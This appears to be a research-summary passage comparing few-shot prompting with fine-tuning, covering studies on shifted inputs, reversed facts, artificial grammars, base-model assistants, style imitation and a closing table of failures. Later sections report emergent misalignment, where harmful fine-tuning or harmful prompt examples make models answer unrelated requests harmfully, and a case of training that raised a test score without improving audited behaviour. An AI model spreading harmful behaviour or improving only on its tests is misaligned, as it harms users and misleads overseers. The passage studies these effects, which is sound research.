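Suppose the company puts six examples in a large model's prompt, fine-tunes a small model on 5,000, and finds that one model routes mail better than the other. The difference could come from the method, the model or the number of examples. A fair test would start from the same model, use the same examples and score both versions on the same messages. Both methods would also need equal effort, because trying ten training settings but only one prompt is likely to favour fine-tuning.

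Computation is harder to equalise than data, because fine-tuning takes a lot of it once, while examples in a prompt add to the computation for every query. For this reason, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) held the data equal but not the computation.

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods under equal conditions and reached a different conclusion from earlier studies. Those studies had concluded that examples in a prompt work better than fine-tuning under distribution shift, but one of them had compared GPT-3 with a fine-tuned model about 500 times smaller. The 2023 paper applied both methods to the same OPT models, a family of base models with 125 million to 30 billion weights, using 16 examples each time. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows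 from another, and the shifted queries came from HANS, the dataset designed to expose shortcuts. The table shows fine-tuning's lead on those queries, in percentage points, when the examples came from each of two standard datasets.

| Model size | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion weights | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Prompting's apparent advantage had therefore come largely from the larger model. The table doesn't support the paper's stronger conclusion, that fine-tuning also won at 30 billion weights. This discrepancy probably comes from how the researchers chose among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. For the table they kept the checkpoint that did best on queries like the examples, but for their main results they selected by performance on the shifted queries. A company can do that only if it has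 some labelled messages of that kind. It might not need many, since 50 were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones in one of the larger models.

The results of both prompting and fine-tuning varied widely depending on which 16 examples were used. Fine-tuning improved with up to 128 examples, but an OPT prompt could fit only about 32. That limit matters less now because current models accept much longer prompts.

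### Reversed facts

A model can learn a statement through fine-tuning and still be unable to use it in reverse. For example, a model trained on "Lamps ship from the Leeds warehouse" might be unable to answer "What ships from Leeds?"

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used an existing set of 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description first and measured the probability the model assigned to the right name and to three wrong ones.

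The model was almost always right when the whole set was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after plain fine-tuning on the same sentences. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing, which would be right a quarter of the time, partly because of its training set. In that set, the names of a second group of celebrities sometimes came after their descriptions. The model had learned to produce those names in that position, and preferred them regardless of the description. Its near-zero score therefore reflects this bias as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

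Prompting had a smaller advantage in other tests, including those that compared invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and those that replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. With syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements, fine-tuning did somewhat better than guessing and prompting did much better than fine-tuning.

The most realistic test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Prompting did moderately better than fine-tuning on rephrased facts, reversals and syllogisms. It did only minimally better on held-out categories, where the training material gave a thing's parent category and the model had to infer everything else. Models with plain fine-tuning got some reversals right, probably because other statements about the same things supported the answer. The data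 were not perfectly matched, because the prompt contained only about an eighth of the articles. It was kept short because many articles repeated the same facts and longer prompts had confused the model.

Lampinen and colleagues then combined the two methods by having a model read the material in its prompt, write out what followed from it, and adding these inferences to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as prompting on the celebrities and better on several other tests. This makes fine-tuning look more capable, but someone has to foresee which inferences will matter. One of the instructions for writing the inferences included an example that turned "taller than" into "shorter than", the kind of reversal that some of the tests required.

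The results come from one model family, without a reasoning mode. On the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. The material was also mostly facts, whereas the refund desk's examples demonstrate behaviour.

A preliminary experiment came closer to that. The model had to rewrite mathematical expressions by invented rules, for instance changing 64ˣ to x⁶⁴ and "sin" to "meep". Prompting generally did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but adding more hardly changed its results, while fine-tuning improved steadily. The scores measured how much the model's output overlapped with the text of the right answer, so they don't show how often the whole answer was correct.

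### Learning an artificial language

Ghosh and colleagues found that a different method did better when the task was to continue a pattern. They wrote grammars that generate strings of symbols. In one, for example, one unit can become either "3 1" or "1 2 3", and larger units combine smaller ones. They gave valid strings, without instructions, to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights.

Raw probabilities aren't comparable between the two methods because both the weights and the text before each test string differ. The researchers therefore measured whether a model assigned higher probability to valid strings than to invalid ones that differed by a single edit. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every valid string was more probable than every invalid one.

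After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged from 0.59 (Llama-3) to 0.78 (Qwen and Mistral). Fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods used the same number of strings, and its lead grew as that number increased. Prompting came close in only a few models, such as Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

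To test the model on unfamiliar inputs, Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five rules of the grammar after the model had learned the original. Prompting and fine-tuning performed almost equally, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless recommend prompting for unfamiliar languages, on the grounds that it leaves the model's general abilities intact. That may be a sensible precaution, but prompting showed no advantage in the experiment. The low scores on languages with more changed rules aren't a failure to follow the examples, since nothing in the original strings indicated which rules would change.

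Prompting was more sensitive than fine-tuning to which symbols were used. It did worst with tokens that had rarely appeared in the model's training data, while fine-tuning worked well with them. A company with unusual filing codes might see the same difference.

These results are consistent with those of Lampinen and colleagues if the two methods have different strengths. Fine-tuning goes over the same material many times, which suits a regular pattern that continues in new inputs. A model can consult a fact in its prompt while answering, which helps when a question uses the fact in a new way. However, the tie on changed grammars and the poor results on held-out categories suggest that prompting does not generally solve distribution shift. Ghosh and colleagues also found fine-tuning ahead on shifted queries when they repeated Mosbach and colleagues' kind of test on MNLI, so fine-tuning is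 not generally worse under distribution shift.

### Assistant behaviour from three examples

Examples can also stand in for post-training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues gave base models a prompt with general rules for an assistant and three example answers. Each example began by engaging with the question, and one responded carefully to a question about torturing a friend. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the base models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

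| Model | Base model, no examples | Base model, rules and three examples | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | No figure | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Lin and colleagues argue that post-training mainly teaches style, and that the knowledge comes from the base model. When they compared Llama-2-7B with its post-trained version token by token, the base model's first choice matched the post-trained model's on 77.7% of tokens. Most of the clear differences were in refusals or in words such as "However" and "Thank". But at each step the base model was given the answer the post-trained model had written so far. A polite opening or the first words of a refusal may determine much of what follows, so the two models would differ more if each wrote its own answer.

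Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, a standard set of questions with follow-ups. The table gives scores out of 10 for the first answer, then for the answer to the follow-up.

| Model | Base model, rules and three examples | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 6.61 | 7.37 / 7.03 |
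| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 / 5.31 | 8.27 / 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 5.09 | 8.96 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 5.04 | 8.96 / 9.03 |

The base models did worse on most first answers and on every follow-up. This comparison isn't matched either, because the developers used far more than three examples in post-training. Zhao and colleagues also found that the examples contributed less than Lin and colleagues' results suggested. Lin and colleagues always had the model pick the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With those settings and no examples, one version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt.

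Matching each answer to its question mattered a great deal. When Zhao and colleagues moved each answer to the next question in a prompt with six examples, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 7.81 to 2.13, far below the 6.25 it got with no examples. Min and colleagues had found that random labels did little harm. But a wrong label still has the right form, whereas an essay on the wrong subject may show the model that it should ignore the question. Three answers without questions worked almost as well as three correct pairs, which means that much of the benefit came from the style of the answers.

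Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning, using the same high-quality questions and answers for both. On first answers, the two methods did equally well with Mistral-7B up to about 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning kept improving. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best result. Prompting stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples in both models.

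Fine-tuning and prompting differed most clearly in answers to follow-up questions. None of the examples included a follow-up question, yet fine-tuning on more of them improved these answers. Adding more of them to the prompt made the answers worse, eventually worse than the base model's answers without examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prompted model follows the form of the examples too closely. Two-turn examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. If the refund desk wants its model to hold a conversation, it should include at least one example with a follow-up question and answer.

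### Imitating a person's style

A user who wants a model to write in a particular person's style usually has no rule to give it and has to rely on samples. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, tested how well models imitate a style from samples, using texts by more than 400 ordinary writers. They gave models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five samples from one writer and a summary of a further text, and asked them to write that text in the writer's style. Programs trained to recognise authors then judged the results.

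The models imitated writers' styles more closely in news articles and emails than in blogs and forum posts, where they tended to fall back on a generic tone. More samples helped only a little. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that prompted imitation worked best with five excerpts, although the researchers tried up to 20. According to *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), it is still disputed whether such imitations can fool authorship-checking programs.

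*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with professionally trained writers, and fine-tuning made a large difference. Both wrote short passages in the style of famous authors, and readers chose between the passages without knowing which ones a model had written. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first worked from instructions and a few examples. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

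Their main results are odds ratios, which can look more dramatic than they are. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the human's. If readers choose the model's passage with probability p, it equals

(p / (1 − p))²

so a ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the model's passage about 74% of the time. The table converts the other ratios in the same way.

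| Readers and question | Model prompted with examples | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert readers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Expert readers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among experts. The comparison gives fine-tuning an author's whole output but puts only a few excerpts in the prompt. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no clear relation between the amount of text by an author and how well the imitation succeeded, but even their smallest collections were much larger than a few excerpts. The result therefore shows what a company can gain by fine-tuning on a large archive, but not which method works better with only five letters.

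### Fine-tuning that changes unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave badly in other areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the original case, models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could partly predict where this would happen before training. They used models with 14 to 32 billion weights and four kinds of training data, including insecure code and bad medical advice. The prediction took three steps:

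1. They ran the original model on the training prompts, recorded its internal vectors at a middle layer, and averaged them.
2. They did the same for each of 822 unrelated test prompts, and measured how far each prompt's vector was from the average, as 1 minus the cosine similarity.
3. After fine-tuning, they had GPT-5.4 score how harmful the model's answer to each test prompt was.

Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Before the harmful training, it was −0.07. The researchers averaged scores across prompts at similar distances and reported the layer that worked best, so predictions for a single prompt may be less accurate. For three of the four datasets, the closest prompts also tended to be the most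 open-ended, which may account for part of the relation.

The form of the training data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote requests for advice as programming tasks with the same harmful content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by roughly half on average. Full replies to customers are more like ordinary conversation than one-word labels are, so a company has a reason to expect more side effects from fine-tuning on replies than on labels, though nobody has tested this for a task like the refund desk.

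The effects of fine-tuning may spread beyond the training examples because it changes a model's calculations in largely the same way for every input. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned 18 models on 26 tasks and behaviours using LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights. They split the resulting change in each model's calculations into an average over all inputs and a remainder that differed between inputs. The average alone preserved about 85% of the improvement.

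A push that applies to every input could easily affect requests outside the training data. Later layers combine it with the content of each request, so its effect could differ between requests, which is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding about distance. But Gröger and colleagues studied how models acquire useful skills, and the link to harmful behaviour is only a guess.

The effect of examples in the prompt depended more on changes that varied with the input than the effect of fine-tuning did. The average change from examples also shared almost no direction with the average change from fine-tuning.

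Examples in a prompt can also cause bad behaviour to spread beyond the subject of the examples, at least in some models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of risky financial advice, then asked it about a wide range of subjects. Misaligned responses were 30 percentage points more common when the advice appeared as examples of an assistant's answers than when it appeared as documents to consult. The gap was 32 points with dangerous advice about extreme sports. The rate with documents stayed below 1%.

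The effect depended on the model reading the text as behaviour to continue. Labelling the question-and-answer pairs as negative examples removed the effect, and asking the model to continue the style of the documents raised the documents' rate from 0% to 68%. Several other leading and open models showed no gap between examples and documents. A company would need to run a short test to find out whether its model is one of them.

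Bad examples in a prompt do less lasting damage than fine-tuning on them, because deleting them from the prompt ends their effect, while a fine-tuned model carries the change into every conversation. A measure that predicts how harmful a fine-tuned model's answers will be may also not work for a prompted model. When Li and colleagues used a prompt to give models an evil persona, distance from the training data no longer predicted how harmful the answers were.

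### Training on cases and training on reasons

Good behaviour learned through fine-tuning can fail to spread to other cases, even when the developer wants it to. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained an older Claude model directly on cases like those in a test, the model's score improved on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. The company would face the same problem if it fine-tuned a model on refund messages written for its own test set and took the higher score as evidence of how the model would handle the whole inbox.

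Other kinds of training carried over better to new situations. When Anthropic trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. These materials differed from the test cases in several ways, so the explanations in them may not be the only reason they helped.

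Two things might explain why narrow bad examples spread while narrow good ones do not. Both may spread only to similar requests, and the audits may have been too different from the training cases. Alternatively, a model may learn from a set of good examples how to handle one kind of test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. A company that wants a policy to carry over could include the reasons for it in the training material, but it would have to test the model on new kinds of case to find out whether this had worked.

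### Failures by method

Some failures affect both methods, while others are much more likely with one. The table lists what makes each failure more likely and a test that would expose it.

| Method | Failure | What predicts it | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | The model follows a shortcut | Every example fits both the shortcut and the intended rule | Test messages on which the two rules disagree |
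| Both | Accuracy drops on new kinds of input | Inputs that differ from the examples in language, length or structure | Compare matched and shifted messages, changing one feature at a time |
| Examples in the prompt | The model keeps to its trained default | An unusual policy and few examples | Relabel the examples and see whether the answers change |
| Examples in the prompt | Answers change with order or layout | A small model and messages that it finds hard to classify | Repeat the test with several equivalent prompts |
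| Examples in the prompt | The model copies the form of the examples where it doesn't fit | Short, repeated answers, or examples without follow-up questions | Ask for a different form of answer, and ask follow-up questions |
| Examples in the prompt | The examples override an instruction | Many answers that contradict it, especially short and identical ones | Add contrary answers gradually and record when the model stops following the instruction |
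| Examples in the prompt | Imitation of a style stops improving | Informal writing and only a few samples | Have readers compare the results with the person's own texts |
| Examples in the prompt | Harmful examples affect other subjects | A susceptible model and text that appears as behaviour to continue | Ask unrelated questions with and without the examples |
| Fine-tuning | The model can't use a fact in a new direction | Training text that states the fact in only one direction | Ask reversed questions and questions that combine two facts |
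| Fine-tuning | Results vary between training runs | Few examples and checkpoints chosen on familiar inputs | Repeat the training and test several checkpoints on shifted messages |
| Fine-tuning | Improvement is limited to cases like the test | Training cases that closely resemble the test | Have someone who hasn't seen the training data write a separate audit |
| Fine-tuning | Bad behaviour spreads to other requests | Harmful training data, and requests that are close to it in the original model's vectors | Compare answers to unrelated requests before and after training, starting with the closest |
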